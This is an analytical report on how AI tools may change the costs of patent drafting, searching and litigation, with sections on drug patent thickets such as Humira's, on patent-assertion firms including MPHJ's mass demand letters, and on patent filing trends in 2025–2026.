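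Once a demand arrives, the defendant's managers want to know how much they could lose, how long the case will take and what it will cost. Fish & Richardson thinks AI may produce these estimates faster. Early estimates are valuable to a defendant who would otherwise settle out of uncertainty, but the firm doesn't quantify the saving.

Another option is defensive publication, in which a company publishes a description of an idea so that nobody else can patent it later. AI could generate thousands of variations at little cost. But a publication only counts against patents with a later filing date, not against existing patents or continuations that claim an earlier date. Publishing so many variations would also give patent examiners more to search.

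A challenger who finds prior art must still get the patent cancelled, usually through inter partes review (IPR), a trial at the patent office over whether prior art invalidates the patent. AIPLA puts the median cost through the hearing at $300,000 to $500,000, depending on the technology, excluding the prior art search and the patent office's basic fees of $51,875. Even a perfect, free search tool would therefore barely reduce the total cost. The office has also become less likely to hear challenges. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*, it agreed to hear 33.6 percent of petitions against non-practicing entities in late 2025, down from 64.6 percent at the start of that year.

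### Do both sides gain equally?

Attackers and defenders can buy the same software, so AI would seem to cut their costs by about the same percentage. When AIPLA asked lawyers to compare the costs of bringing and defending a patent suit, half of those who answered said they were about the same, and the rest split almost evenly over which was higher. In a case that runs to the end, equal percentage savings would give neither side much advantage over the other.

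But the owner chooses which cases to bring, while a defendant has to answer any suit it receives. After screening 10,000 pairs of patents and products, the owner can sue on the best ten. A defendant also has to beat every claim, since infringing one valid claim is enough to lose. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of defeating each of ten claims, independently. Its chance of defeating all ten is only 35 percent. If better tools raise its chance on each claim to 95 percent, its overall chance rises to 60 percent, but the owner can bring that back down to 36 percent by asserting twenty claims. Adding a claim is usually easier than defeating one, even though real claims overlap, so one piece of prior art may defeat several, and judges often make owners shorten the list before trial.

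Defenders also have some advantages. They know how their products work, while a patent owner has to rely on public information until discovery. A successful challenge removes the patent for everybody, so when an owner sues ten companies, all ten have a reason to look for prior art.

Better AI screening also has legitimate uses, such as finding a company that is copying a real invention. Fish & Richardson expects the average suit to become stronger. But if the patent is weak, a convincing claim chart only makes the threat harder to dismiss.

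AI probably helps the owner more than the defendant before a suit and shortly after filing. This is an inference from the work each side does, since nobody seems to have measured both sides' costs in the same set of cases. The gap should narrow if the case goes through discovery and trial, where the owner also has to pay for expensive lawyers and experts.

### Will the savings last?

In Tullock's contest, both sides spend what they save on more argument, and Curl and colleagues expect real litigation to work in much the same way. They distinguish outputs, such as briefs and motions, from outcomes, such as a favorable settlement. Clients pay for outcomes, which in a dispute depend on doing better than the other side.

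Curl and colleagues put discovery, their main example, at a third to a half of litigation costs when the parties use it. Either side can make work for the other by requesting or handing over far more than the case needs. A trade association of defense lawyers, which is not a neutral source, estimated that parties produce over a thousand pages for each page that a court sees at trial. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportional to the case. But Curl and colleagues point out that if each document becomes cheaper to review, judges may allow more documents. The limit would then loosen as the technology improves. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to object to more discovery.

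More legal work can be worthwhile. The same paper notes that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, and that one legal scholar sees this growth as a useful response to new legal risks. A broader search for evidence might also help a court reach the right result. The arms-race argument is strongest where one side creates work mainly to make the other side pay for it.

How much AI saves each side also depends on whether the opponent controls the amount of work, as it does in discovery. Searching is different, because a defendant can't make a patent owner compare more patents with more products, and the owner can't add to the prior art that existed before its patent. Both sides should therefore keep most of what they save on searching. The owner can go straight from a search to a demand letter or a complaint, but the defendant has to take what it finds into an expensive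 proceeding, where the owner can add to the work.

### Costs step by step

The estimates below are rough. Those for drafting and legal opinions assume that a lawyer still checks everything at $525 an hour, and the number of hours is a guess. For discovery and motions, the low figure is based on a 30 percent saving, as in the highlighting experiment, and the high figure on no saving, because extra work absorbs it. Lawsuit costs are for defending a suit by a non-practicing entity with $1 million to $10 million at risk. The costs of discovery and trial are differences between AIPLA's medians, so they are approximate.

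| Step | Old cost | Likely cost with AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a patent application | $8,000–12,000 | $2,500–5,000 | Moderate: agents often produce usable drafts, but no survey yet shows lower prices |
| Official fees up to issue | $3,290 | $3,290 | Strong: published fees, which have recently risen |
| Each reply to an examiner | $2,250–3,500 | $1,500–3,500 | Weak: agents usually failed this task |
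| Comparing one patent with one product | $7,500 | A few dollars for a first pass; $1,500–4,000 after a lawyer's check | Weak: matching is still unreliable, and the savings are forecasts |
| Complaint, answer and opening stage | $50,000 | $35,000–50,000 | Weak: the only measured savings come from other legal tasks |
| Discovery, motions and claim construction | About $400,000 | $280,000–400,000, or more if volume grows | Weak: depends on how the other side and the judge respond |
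| Experts at trial, trial and appeal | About $900,000 | $800,000–900,000 | Moderate that the saving is small; weak on the amount |
| Opinion on whether a patent is valid | $10,000 | $3,000–6,000 | Weak to moderate: the best agent found about half of the known prior art |
| IPR through the hearing, for an electrical or computer patent | $355,000 plus $51,875 in fees | $250,000–355,000 plus the same fees | Strong on fees; weak on legal work |

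## Have overlapping patents kept rival drugs off the market, and would AI add more?

Humira, an injection for rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases, is a biologic, a drug that comes from living cells. Its competitors are biosimilars, near-copies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve on less evidence than a new drug needs. AbbVie's main patent on Humira, which covered the active ingredient, expired in 2016. The FDA approved the first Humira biosimilar in September 2016 and had approved six by July 2020, according to the Center for Biosimilars. Biosimilars went on sale in Europe in 2018 but not in the United States until 2023.

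AbbVie held off approved rivals to Humira with later patents on how to formulate, make and use the drug. It sued Boehringer Ingelheim, alleging that the company's rival drug, Cyltezo, infringed 74 patents. Boehringer eventually settled and kept Cyltezo off the US market until 2023, and other biosimilar makers also agreed to wait until then. Buyers challenged these arrangements under antitrust law and lost. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether most of the patents were valid.

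Two lawyers at the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a drug industry trade group, told the Center for Biosimilars that AbbVie had identified as many as 60 Humira patents but litigated only 18. The procedure for biosimilar disputes probably explains much of the gap. *The biologics manufacturing patent notice challenge* (Jefferson and Rai, 2026) describes how the patent owner and the biosimilar maker negotiate a list of patents to litigate first. The owner can bring the rest in a second round once the biosimilar maker gives notice that it plans to start selling, so a rival that won on all 18 Humira patents could still have faced dozens more.

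### How unusual is the American thicket?

*Biological Patent Thickets and Delayed Access to Biosimilars, An American Problem* (Goode and Chao, 2022) is the main comparison between countries. It uses court dockets to count the patents that brand companies asserted against each of the 30 biosimilars that had gone through regulatory review in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. On average, the American count was nine to twelve times as high as the other two. In *An Interview with Rachel Goode, Ph.D, about Biological Patent Thickets* (DeJong and Kumar), Goode gave the totals as 377 patents in the United States, 50 in Canada and 24 in the United Kingdom. In the United States, biosimilars also took longer to go on sale after approval. Goode works for a company that makes biosimilars, so she has an interest in the result, but counting only litigated patents makes the numbers hard to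 inflate.

Goode and Chao's preprint counted 73 American patents on Humira but only 14 inventions, according to Hagen (2022) in *"Patent Thickets" on Biologics and What Could Be Done*. The other 59 patents, about 80 percent, were what Goode and Chao call duplicates, which AbbVie had tied to its earlier patents with terminal disclaimers. AbbVie got 18 American patents and one European patent for additional medical uses of the drug.

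The comparison with Europe is useful because it holds the drug and its owner constant. But Europe set up its approval route for biosimilars several years before Congress created the American one in 2010, and the FDA didn't approve its first biosimilar until 2015. The two markets also differ in how they buy drugs and handle patent disputes. The late American start can't explain much of Humira's delay, though, because the FDA approved the first Humira biosimilar two years before any went on sale in Europe.

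The American patents were broader as well as more numerous. AbbVie got 22 US patents and two European ones on Humira's formulation, all from the same description. That description gave test results for two versions of one recipe and listed many other ingredients that might work. The European office limited AbbVie to the tested ingredients in stated amounts, so a rival could look for another recipe. The USPTO allowed claims that required only a "buffer system", which covers almost any recipe a rival could use. One broad patent may block a competitor better than ten narrow ones, so the count alone can't show how much of the delay came from the number of patents. A language model can list hundreds of untested ingredients at almost no cost, so AI could also make broad claims easier to get wherever a patent office accepts such lists as support.

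### What the patents cost each side

Goode and Chao estimate that a duplicate patent costs about $25,000 to obtain and $774,000 to challenge, so 73 such patents would cost about $1.8 million to obtain and $56.5 million to challenge. Humira brought in $114 billion in revenue between the expiry of its main patent and the arrival of American competition, or roughly $50 million a day. AbbVie could have obtained all 73 patents for less than an hour's revenue. AbbVie would have kept many of those sales even with competitors, but if the patents protected only 1 percent of them, they still returned about 600 times what they cost to obtain.

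AI would have made almost no difference to that calculation, because the cost of drafting was not what limited this thicket. If AI saves about $5,400 on drafting each patent, as estimated earlier for a simple application, it would save about $400,000 on 73 patents, which equals eleven minutes of Humira sales.

By the same arithmetic, $56.5 million shouldn't have stopped the rivals. A share of the Humira market was worth far more than that to a large drug company, and a rival can design around some patents instead of challenging them. The bigger obstacle was probably the risk of losing, which grows with the number of patents, as it does with the number of claims in a suit. A challenger with a 95 percent chance of defeating the patents on each of 14 separate inventions has a 49 percent chance of defeating them all. If all 73 patents were independent, that chance would be 2 percent. The same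 prior art often invalidates duplicate patents, so the true figure is probably closer to 49 percent, and the duplicates mostly add expense and time.

A rival can also start selling before the dispute is over. Frakes and Wasserman (2026), in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs*, think few biosimilar makers would. A company that loses after launching may have to repay the brand's lost profits, which would almost certainly exceed the rival's earnings because biosimilars sell for less. The trade group's lawyers disagree, noting that some biosimilar makers do launch early, which suggests that the patents don't deter them much. Either way, a company that defeats a patent opens the market to competitors that paid nothing toward the case. A settlement with a guaranteed entry date avoids both problems, and cheaper legal research wouldn't do much to change that.

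Pills can follow the same pattern. Revlimid, a capsule for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, is a small-molecule drug, so chemists can synthesize exact copies, called generics. The patent on the molecule expired in 2019, but the manufacturer, Celgene, also held patents on crystal forms of the drug, on treatment methods and on the safety program that keeps it away from pregnant patients. In 2015, Celgene settled with its first challenger, Natco, which agreed to start selling small quantities in March 2022 and not to sell without limit until the end of January 2026. Other generic makers later accepted similar terms. A seller with a capped supply has little reason to cut its price, so patients gained less from the first generics than they would have from unlimited sales.

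### Do more patents mean a longer wait?

Humira and Revlimid are famous because the delays to their rivals were long and expensive, so they can't show what extra patents usually do. In a November letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the IP Policy Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Akron's law school, wrote that patent counts do not predict when generics arrive. It noted that the time from a brand's launch to its first generic had stayed at roughly 13 to 14 years for decades, even as reported patent counts rose.

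The institute also cited Morris and Kresh's *Pharmaceutical "Nominal Patent Life" Versus "Effective Patent Life," Revisited* (2024), a study of 131 of the top-selling small-molecule drugs of 2012. (Morris has also written for the institute.) Patents and other exclusive rights nominally protected the average drug for 19.1 years after launch, but the average time without generic competition was 13.4 years. Morris and Kresh found no statistically significant correlation between a drug's number of patents and how long it went without competition. They suggest later patents are often easy to avoid. For example, a generic maker can leave a patented use off its label, and doctors can split or double a pill to get around a patent on a dose. Morris and Kresh found approval letters for the first generics of 87 drugs. In 26 of those cases, the generic maker had challenged the brand company's last-expiring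 patent and the brand company didn't sue.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies take out more patents on drugs that sell well, which are also the drugs generic makers most want to copy. Written Description's *Hemphill Sampat on Pharma Market Life* (2011), a blog post about a study, reports that drugs with higher sales had longer patent terms on paper but no more time without competition. Generic makers were more likely to challenge high-selling drugs and those with longer patent terms. Extra patents may therefore delay entry while extra challenges speed it up, leaving no visible correlation. Even if the two effects cancel exactly, both sides have paid lawyers without changing when generics enter, as in Tullock's example of the burglar and the householder.

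Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, estimated how much an extra patent delays generic competition by using differences in how often patent examiners approve applications. Those differences presumably have little to do with the drug. Across 267 new small-molecule drugs, each additional secondary patent (one on something other than the active ingredient) delayed the first generic by 10.6 months. The average drug had 3.4 secondary patents before a generic arrived, which implies about three years of delay, or 22 percent of its time without competition. The HIV treatment Kaletra, one of the drugs in the study, had 28 listed patents. Its first generic arrived in December 2016, more than two and a half years after the main patent expired.

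Schultz and Brant (2026), in *Evidence on Drug Patents, Not Metaphors*, say that Congress should ask witnesses whether they have evidence of delayed competition or only patent counts. Gupta's estimate comes closest to meeting that fair demand. It depends on the assumption that examiners affect generic entry only through the patents they grant, which is plausible but hard to prove. The estimate also can't be multiplied across a large portfolio, since at 10.6 months each, Humira's 73 patents would have added 64 years. The first few secondary patents presumably cause most of the delay, so any that AI added to a large portfolio would probably cause less.

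### What about other biologics?

Morris and Kresh left out biologics, and Gupta's data came from the FDA's patent list for small-molecule drugs, so neither study covers a thicket like Humira's. Frakes and Wasserman built a database of patents on all 515 biologics the FDA had approved. The average biologic with any patents had 22.8, compared with 3.8 for small-molecule drugs, although the second count leaves out manufacturing patents. Having many patents is therefore common among biologics, but Humira is an extreme case. About 31 percent of the biologic patents had terminal disclaimers, compared with 80 percent of Humira's, and fewer than 3 percent of biologics had more than 100 patents.

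Frakes and Wasserman also measured how long biologics went without competition. Among the 20 that had an approved biosimilar, the average was 18.6 years, against 13 to 14 for small-molecule drugs. Patents can't account for all of the difference. Some of these biologics went on sale long before 2010, when biosimilars first got a shorter route to approval, and the law now gives every new biologic twelve years of protection from biosimilars whether or not it has patents. But most biologics don't have an approved competitor yet, so the average for all biologics may be longer.

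The typical delay depends on which drugs are in the sample. Goode and Chao estimate, according to Hagen, that thickets delay a biosimilar's market entry by an average of 34 months. The trade group's lawyers give a median of 6.2 months from approval to launch for 20 biosimilars, leaving out copies of Humira and of Enbrel, another arthritis drug with a long delay. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but both are consistent with most biosimilars arriving fairly soon and a few being delayed for years. Because those few include copies of some very expensive drugs, a median that omits them is a poor guide to the cost to patients.

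Some evidence fits the idea that large patent portfolios delay rival drugs by persuading their makers to settle. The Center for Biosimilars' *What Types of Patents Are to Blame for Biosimilar Market Delays?* describes a study by Williamson and colleagues (2024) of biosimilars approved up to 2021. When the parties settled during litigation, the brand company had asserted a median of 35 more patents than in cases where the biosimilar maker lost, and 38 more than in cases where it won. The sample was small, however. Delays also tended to be longer when a higher share of the patents covered ingredients and treatments, and shorter when a higher share covered manufacturing.

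Even a few patents can be enough to delay a rival drug. The IP Policy Institute's letter cites Stelara, a drug for psoriasis and bowel disease, as a biologic without a patent thicket, because its owner asserted only six patents against Amgen's biosimilar. Yet under a settlement of that case, Amgen did not launch until January 2025, more than a year after the FDA approved its product. The example supports the institute's argument that patent counts are a poor guide to delay.

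### Do the later patents deserve protection?

A delay isn't necessarily harmful if the later patents paid for something useful. Mueller, Lake and colleagues (2026), who include employees of Merck and Eli Lilly, report in the white paper *Debunking Biopharmaceutical Patent Myths* that 65 percent of cancer drugs gained FDA approval for new uses between 2008 and 2018, about half of them in new disease areas. Companies have to run trials to win these approvals, and they would have less reason to do so if competitors could immediately sell the drug for the new use.

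Mueller and colleagues also show that patent counts can be badly misleading. An advocacy group, the Initiative for Medicines, Access & Knowledge, attributed 73 US patents to the leukemia drug Gleevec and predicted no generics before 2029, but generics went on sale in 2016. Novartis, the drug's maker, said that excluding expired patents and applications that had never become patents left only five patents covering the drug, plus up to four on ways of making it that rivals could avoid.

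This criticism doesn't affect Goode and Chao's count of litigated patents, but their use of "duplicate" is open to dispute. The IP Policy Institute argues that a group of patents linked by terminal disclaimers works much like one patent with many claims, and that an owner can't know which claims matter until it learns how the rival makes its product. Goode answered a similar point in her interview by saying she had yet to hear a good reason for needing several patents on inventions that aren't distinct. The owner loses little by putting the claims in one patent if the group works like one, and if it doesn't, the most likely reason is that several patents are harder to defeat.

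Frakes and Wasserman's earlier research partly supports both sides. They compared American drug patents with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. Secondary patents were weaker on average than patents on active ingredients, but many seemed to reflect real innovation. In their companion paper, *Strategic Patenting* (2025), they study how companies responded when Congress opened the short approval route for biosimilars in 2010. They conclude that a wish to block biosimilars drives much of the patenting on biologics, though a company with that motive may still have invented something.

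### Where drafting costs could matter

Cheaper drafting can add patents only where the old cost kept someone from filing. If one more patent has a 1 percent chance of delaying a competitor by six months, and all sales count as profit, the patent is worth half a percent of the drug's annual sales. The table compares that value with the old cost of $25,000 and a cost of $19,600, assuming AI saves $5,400.

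| Annual sales | Value of one more patent | Worth it at $25,000? | Worth it at $19,600? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion (Humira's average) | $95 million | Yes | Yes |
| $500 million | $2.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $4.5 million | $22,500 | No | Yes |
| $2 million | $10,000 | No | No |

AI changes whether another patent is worth filing only for drugs with sales between $3.9 million and $5 million. If the chance of delaying a rival were 0.1 percent, the range would be $39 million to $50 million. Whatever that chance is, AI lowers the minimum sales that justify another patent by about a fifth. A larger reduction would require lower official fees or cheaper replies to examiners, and AI has done little to reduce either cost.

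Drugs with small sales have room for more patents. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 93 percent of small-molecule drugs and 35 percent of biologics have fewer than ten. An extra patent may also be a bigger obstacle to a generic when the drug's sales are small. A generic that took half of a $4.5 million market at half the price would earn about $1.1 million a year, so challenging one patent, at $774,000, would use up most of its first year's revenue. Delaying a generic of such a drug would cost patients far less in total than the delay of Humira's rivals did, but fewer people would be watching for it.

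AI may have more effect on what companies claim than on how many patents they own. Jefferson and Rai studied nine leading biologics companies and found that all of them accumulate more patents in the United States than in Europe or Japan, partly by filing continuations for years. One Regeneron patent family had 65 American patents and applications, and some families stayed active for almost 20 years. Biosimilar makers are reluctant to reveal their manufacturing processes at the start of a dispute, and Jefferson and Rai suggest this may be because patent owners can aim new claims at a competitor's product. Software that quickly drafts claims to match a rival's process would give biosimilar makers more reason to withhold that information.

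In other industries, cheap patents are less likely to keep a rival out altogether. Mueller and colleagues cite a USPTO study that found large patent families 2.5 times more common in semiconductors and electrical systems than in drugs. In *Why Pharmaceutical Patent Thickets Are Unique*, Carrier and Tu (2024) reject using such comparisons to play down drug thickets. Goode argues that a phone maker can design around a patent and wants its phone to be different anyway, while a biosimilar has to be nearly identical to the original. The closest parallels to drugs are probably products that must match something else to work, such as replacement parts.

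At $25,000 each, patents are a serious expense for a small company, and cheap AI labor may let it protect inventions it would otherwise have left open to copying. The company could also build a small patent thicket, but enforcing it in court would be expensive. Frakes and Wasserman cite a median cost of $3.6 million per side to take a patent case through trial and appeal when more than $25 million is at stake. A small owner that can't afford that needs a backer or a buyer for its patents.

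## How do patent-assertion firms make money, and is AI multiplying their suits?

That buyer is often a patent-assertion entity, a firm that makes money by licensing patents and suing over them instead of selling products. Because it sells no products, a defendant can't countersue it for infringement. Critics call these firms patent trolls. Data providers usually count a broader class, non-practicing entities (NPEs), which also includes inventors who enforce their own patents.

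Patent-assertion firms keep most of their deals secret, so for years outsiders could judge them only by their lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, used its legal powers to demand their confidential records. Its report, *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), covers 22 firms and their affiliates from January 2009 to September 2014. The FTC found two very different types of business, and a separate FTC case documents a third, which relies on letters sent in bulk.

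### Big portfolios and quick settlements

Four of the 22 firms licensed large portfolios. They raised money from investors, bought hundreds or thousands of patents, and offered companies a licence to the whole collection. Their executives typically started by calling someone they knew at the target company, and 71 percent of their licences came without a lawsuit. These four firms signed 9 percent of the licences in the study but took in 80 percent of the revenue, about $3.2 billion, or roughly $15 million per paying licence.

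The other 18 firms sued first and negotiated afterwards. Many had one to three owners, no other employees and no office outside the owners' homes. They usually acquired a few patents by promising the seller a share of future income, and hired lawyers who also worked for a share. These firms filed 96 percent of the cases in the study and collected about $800 million. Most of their cases involved a single patent, and two-thirds of those that settled did so within a year. More than 30 percent of their licences brought in less than $50,000, and 77 percent less than $300,000.

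The FTC called the firms' behavior "consistent with nuisance litigation" because most settlements were below $300,000. It chose that benchmark because it was the lowest cost of defending an NPE suit through discovery in AIPLA's 2013 survey. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC’s PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the benchmark rests on one survey. A critic quoted in the Practising Law Institute's *FTC report has no harsh words for patent trolls* argues that a nuisance claim is one where the patent is invalid or the defendant doesn't infringe it, whatever the size of the payment.

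The critics have a point, because a shop with modest sales might owe only $40,000 for a real infringement, and a fair settlement would then look just like a nuisance payment. The FTC also found that companies often paid very different amounts for the same patents, sometimes by a factor of more than 20. Differences in sales could explain that, but so could differences in how badly each company wanted to avoid a lawsuit. The licences are stronger evidence of nuisance payments. Many stated that the payment was for ending the dispute and did not represent a reasonable royalty, and several stated that the parties had set the amount to avoid litigation costs. This wording isn't conclusive, because it also keeps a low settlement from becoming the going rate for the patent.

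### Letters to thousands of small businesses

In September 2012, MPHJ Technology Investments bought four patents on sending scanned documents over a network, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Consent Order Settles FTC Complaint Against Patent Assertion Entity* (2014). Many offices had a machine that could do this. Using the names of numerous subsidiaries, MPHJ wrote to small businesses across the United States to say that they were probably infringing and should buy a licence. Some letters suggested a price of $1,200 per employee and others $1,000.

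The patent blog PatLit counts 16,465 businesses that received the first letter. More than 10,000 of them got a second from MPHJ's law firm, and almost 5,000 got a third with a draft complaint attached, usually for the federal court nearest to the recipient. The FTC alleged that more than 9,000 letters falsely claimed that many other companies had already paid. When MPHJ sent the last of these letters, it had sold licences to two of the 8,443 businesses it had contacted, according to the FTC complaint quoted in Electronic Design's *FTC settles with patent troll*. The FTC also alleged that MPHJ did not intend to sue the businesses that ignored it, and MPHJ never did sue them. MPHJ and its law firm settled in 2014 by agreeing to stop making deceptive claims.

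The FTC found no campaign like this among the 22 firms it studied. However, it chose firms mainly by how many patents they held and how many defendants they sued, so it would probably have missed a company that held four patents and sent mass demand letters. Demand letters leave no public record unless somebody complains, and nobody knows how common such campaigns are.

### Which companies do assertion firms sue?

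Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls*, tested whether non-practicing entities (NPEs) pursue companies that infringe or companies that can pay. They combined lawsuit records from 2005 to 2015 with the accounts of publicly traded companies, which gave them 50,965 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated how the chance of an NPE suit changed with a company's cash, controlling for its size, research spending, patents, stock performance and permanent differences from other companies.

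In an average year, NPEs sued 8.6 percent of the companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash raised that risk by 7.4 percentage points, to 16 percent. But a standard deviation here is $4.3 billion, because a few companies hold enormous amounts, so the effect is large only for the richest companies. For a company whose cash rose from $10 million to $167 million (from the 25th percentile to the 75th), the risk would rise by only about 0.8 points by the paper's own formula. The paper reports more than 14 points for this change, apparently because it left out the last step of the multiplication.

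The comparisons with other lawsuits are stronger evidence of opportunism. Companies with more cash were not more likely to face patent suits from operating companies (those that sell products), or tort, contract, securities, environmental or labor suits. Cohen and his co-authors also looked at conglomerates, where they could separate the profits of divisions that might have used the patent from the profits of those that could not. Both predicted NPE suits to a similar degree. A one-standard-deviation rise in profitability added 0.71 points to the risk if it came from a relevant division and 0.58 if it came from an unrelated one. NPEs were also less likely to sue companies with unusually large teams of patent lawyers, and more likely to sue those already busy with other litigation.

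These findings don't prove that the claims were bad, since an owner with a good claim also wants a defendant who can pay. But inventors suing on their own patents have the same incentive, and in the data a company's cash did not predict whether they sued it. The study leaves out private companies, so it doesn't show how firms like MPHJ choose their targets.

Patent-assertion firms could easily look up how much cash a public company had long before AI, so cheaper screening probably won't change which companies they prefer to sue. It is more likely to help them find additional claims against the same companies.

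### The case for assertion firms

A lone inventor usually can't pay for a patent suit, and a large company that knows this can ignore the inventor's letters. Assertion firms can take over the cost and risk. Some pay for the patent up front, so the inventor gets money even if every later suit fails. Others promise the inventor a share of whatever they collect. In the FTC's study, more than half of the firms reported buying patents from inventors or their employers, and roughly half reported sharing licence income with them.

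It is unclear how much money reached the inventors. The FTC asked the firms, but their records were too different to compare. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that inventors receive only a small fraction of what NPEs win, and found no sign that the payments had significantly increased innovation by small inventors. They also estimate that companies that settled with or lost to an NPE cut their research spending by about 20 percent compared with similar companies. That estimate is less certain than their findings on targeting, because companies that settle or lose may differ from the others in ways the accounts don't show.

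AI could strengthen this defense or make it less relevant. An assertion firm that can cheaply check thousands of neglected patents may find some that large companies are copying. An inventor with the same software could prepare a claim chart and take it to a contingency lawyer without selling the patent. Inventors suing for themselves brought about 10 percent of the NPE suits in Cohen and colleagues' data. If that share grew, NPE suits could increase for reasons that many critics of patent trolls would welcome.

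### Which claims become worth pursuing?

Cheap drafting could affect mass letters most, because they involve no court fees or discovery and almost the whole cost is finding recipients and writing to them. MPHJ copied a form letter 16,000 times without AI, but it couldn't afford to say much about each recipient. At $7,500 each, lawyers' opinions on infringement for the 8,443 businesses it contacted would have cost $63 million. If its two customers had ten employees each and paid $1,200 per employee, MPHJ would have earned $24,000, or $2.84 for each business contacted.

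A rough AI comparison at the $2 assumed earlier would fit within that budget, at least if the letter went by email. The sender could use the recipient's website to describe what the business does and match it to the patent. Such a letter would presumably persuade more people than MPHJ's did. If one recipient in 200 paid $5,000, 10,000 letters would cost about $20,000 and bring in $250,000.

This depends on skipping the lawyer's check, which would add at least $1,500 per letter and eliminate the profit. Skipping it is risky because, as Cohen and colleagues note, newer laws make senders liable for unsubstantiated demands. A shop owner who would once have paid or called a lawyer can also now ask a chatbot whether the claim makes sense, so the best targets would be people frightened enough to pay before they ask anyone.

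Quick-settlement suits fall in between. In the FTC's data, 76 percent of the litigation firms' concluded cases produced a licence. At that rate, an owner that spent $7,500 per case comparing its patent with a product and another $15,000 on drafting, filing and negotiation would break even if the cases that settled brought in about $30,000 each. If AI cut the cost of the comparison to $2,500, including a lawyer's check, and the cost of the other work by 30 percent, the break-even point would fall to about $17,000. Claims that would settle for between $17,000 and $30,000 would then become profitable. Fewer would do so if defendants also saved on legal fees and refused to pay as much.

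Those savings are probably overstated for a firm that reuses its work. Cohen and colleagues found that NPEs filed about 13 suits on each patent they asserted, compared with about three for operating companies. After the first claim chart, the next twelve may need only small changes, which helps explain why so many licences for less than $50,000 were worth signing before AI. The savings should be biggest on patents that nobody has enforced yet, or on products that work differently from the last one the firm charted.

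AI makes much less difference to large portfolio deals. Fifty infringement opinions at $7,500 each would cost $375,000, or 2.5 percent of the average $15 million licence. A firm expecting a deal that size would have paid for them anyway. Its main expenses are buying the patents and, when talks fail, fighting a long lawsuit against a company with good lawyers. When these portfolio firms sued, half of the cases that settled took about two years or more.

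### Have filings gone up?

Unified Patents, which challenges patents, reports that non-practicing entities filed 21.6 percent more district court suits in 2025 than in 2024. ip fray's *U.S. district court patent infringement cases peaked in 2025* (2026) describes a separate count by LexisNexis that put 2025 at a ten-year high. Judging by these counts alone, AI would be an obvious possible cause of the increase.

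| Period | All patent suits | Share filed by NPEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,053 | 51.8% |
| 2025 | 4,531 | 55.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,921 | About 51% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,166 | 55.7% |

But in the first half of 2026 the total fell 18.4 percent from a year earlier. It rebounded in the third quarter, when NPEs filed 650 suits, 28 percent more than in the second. If the fourth quarter matches the average of the first three, 2026 will end with about 4,100 suits, close to the 2024 level.

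The timing of patent suits doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is driving the totals. Unified Patents' figures imply about 2,350 suits in the first half of 2025 and 2,180 in the second, so filings were falling while AI agents were getting better. The level isn't unusual either. The data that Cohen and colleagues used show 6,014 patent suits in 2013, years before a language model could draft a complaint. Suits by assertion firms had more than doubled between 2011 and 2012, from 1,520 to 3,319, after Congress made it harder to name several unrelated defendants in one suit and firms had to sue separately companies they would once have sued together.

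In 2025 and 2026, the patent office also became much less willing to review granted patents, which makes it safer to sue over a weak patent. That could explain the rise in suits in 2025, but review was still hard to get when filings fell in early 2026. Plaintiffs also moved between courts. The Eastern District of Texas, long popular with NPEs, received 44.2 percent of their suits in 2025 and 53.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, the Western District had its slowest quarter of the year as a judge who had handled many patent cases left.

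A few plaintiffs can also noticeably change the totals. One group of companies enforcing patents on gun triggers filed 99 suits in the third quarter, or 8.5 percent of all patent cases. Unified Patents counts these as operating-company suits because one member of the group sells the triggers. Among NPEs, Near Field Electronics and Key Patent Innovations filed 34 suits each that quarter, after filing 32 between them in the first half. NPEs filed 143 more suits in the third quarter than in the second, and these two plaintiffs account for at least 36 of them, or about a quarter.

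The trend also depends on what is counted. RPX's *Q1 in Review* (2026), from a company that tracks patent litigation, counts newly sued defendants instead of cases. It leaves out mass suits against online sellers, which can name hundreds of storefronts at once and often end because nobody responds. By this measure, patent litigation in the first quarter of 2026 was only 3 percent below a year earlier. NPEs sued 18 percent fewer defendants, but operating companies sued 35 percent more.

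RPX also reports that IP Edge has moved away from the quick, high-volume suits that cheap drafting would seem to favor. The firm was for years the country's top patent plaintiff by volume, through companies that sued and settled quickly. It halted most of that business in late 2022, after a Delaware judge began investigating who was behind the companies. It has since turned to funded and insured cases that run much longer, and one of its founders says it is involved in 10 to 15 of them. Some of its old network is becoming active again, but RPX expects the new suits to focus less on quick settlements.

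The totals can't show whether AI is having an effect. Without AI, filings might have fallen further in early 2026. Firms may also be using it to choose better targets, which would raise the average settlement without adding any suits. Demand letters are the part of the business most exposed to cheap drafting, but they don't appear in court data, so their number could grow a great deal without changing these figures. Better measures would be whether each lawyer is filing more suits, and whether firms are suing smaller companies or using patents that nobody had asserted before.

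Suits about AI technology are a separate matter from the use of AI to file suits. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started—But It’s Coming Fast* (2026) counts only 53 suits filed in 2025 over patents in the main class for AI techniques. It predicts more, but the increase would come from the spread of AI products rather than from the use of AI to draft complaints.

### The wrong claim chart

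Individual filings sometimes show how a firm works. RPX (2026) reported in March that Magma Scientific had sued Amazon over its cloud computing service, but the claim chart attached to the complaint was about Apple's Vision Pro headset and a different patent. It was a copy of the chart that Sandstone Innovation, a company with the same team behind it, had filed against Apple on the same day.

The mistake suggests that the team was preparing suits in batches and that nobody properly checked this one before filing it. RPX doesn't mention AI, and the mistake isn't evidence that the team used it. People were attaching the wrong files long before language models existed, and an error-prone AI tool would be more likely to produce a bad chart about Amazon than a copy of one about Apple.

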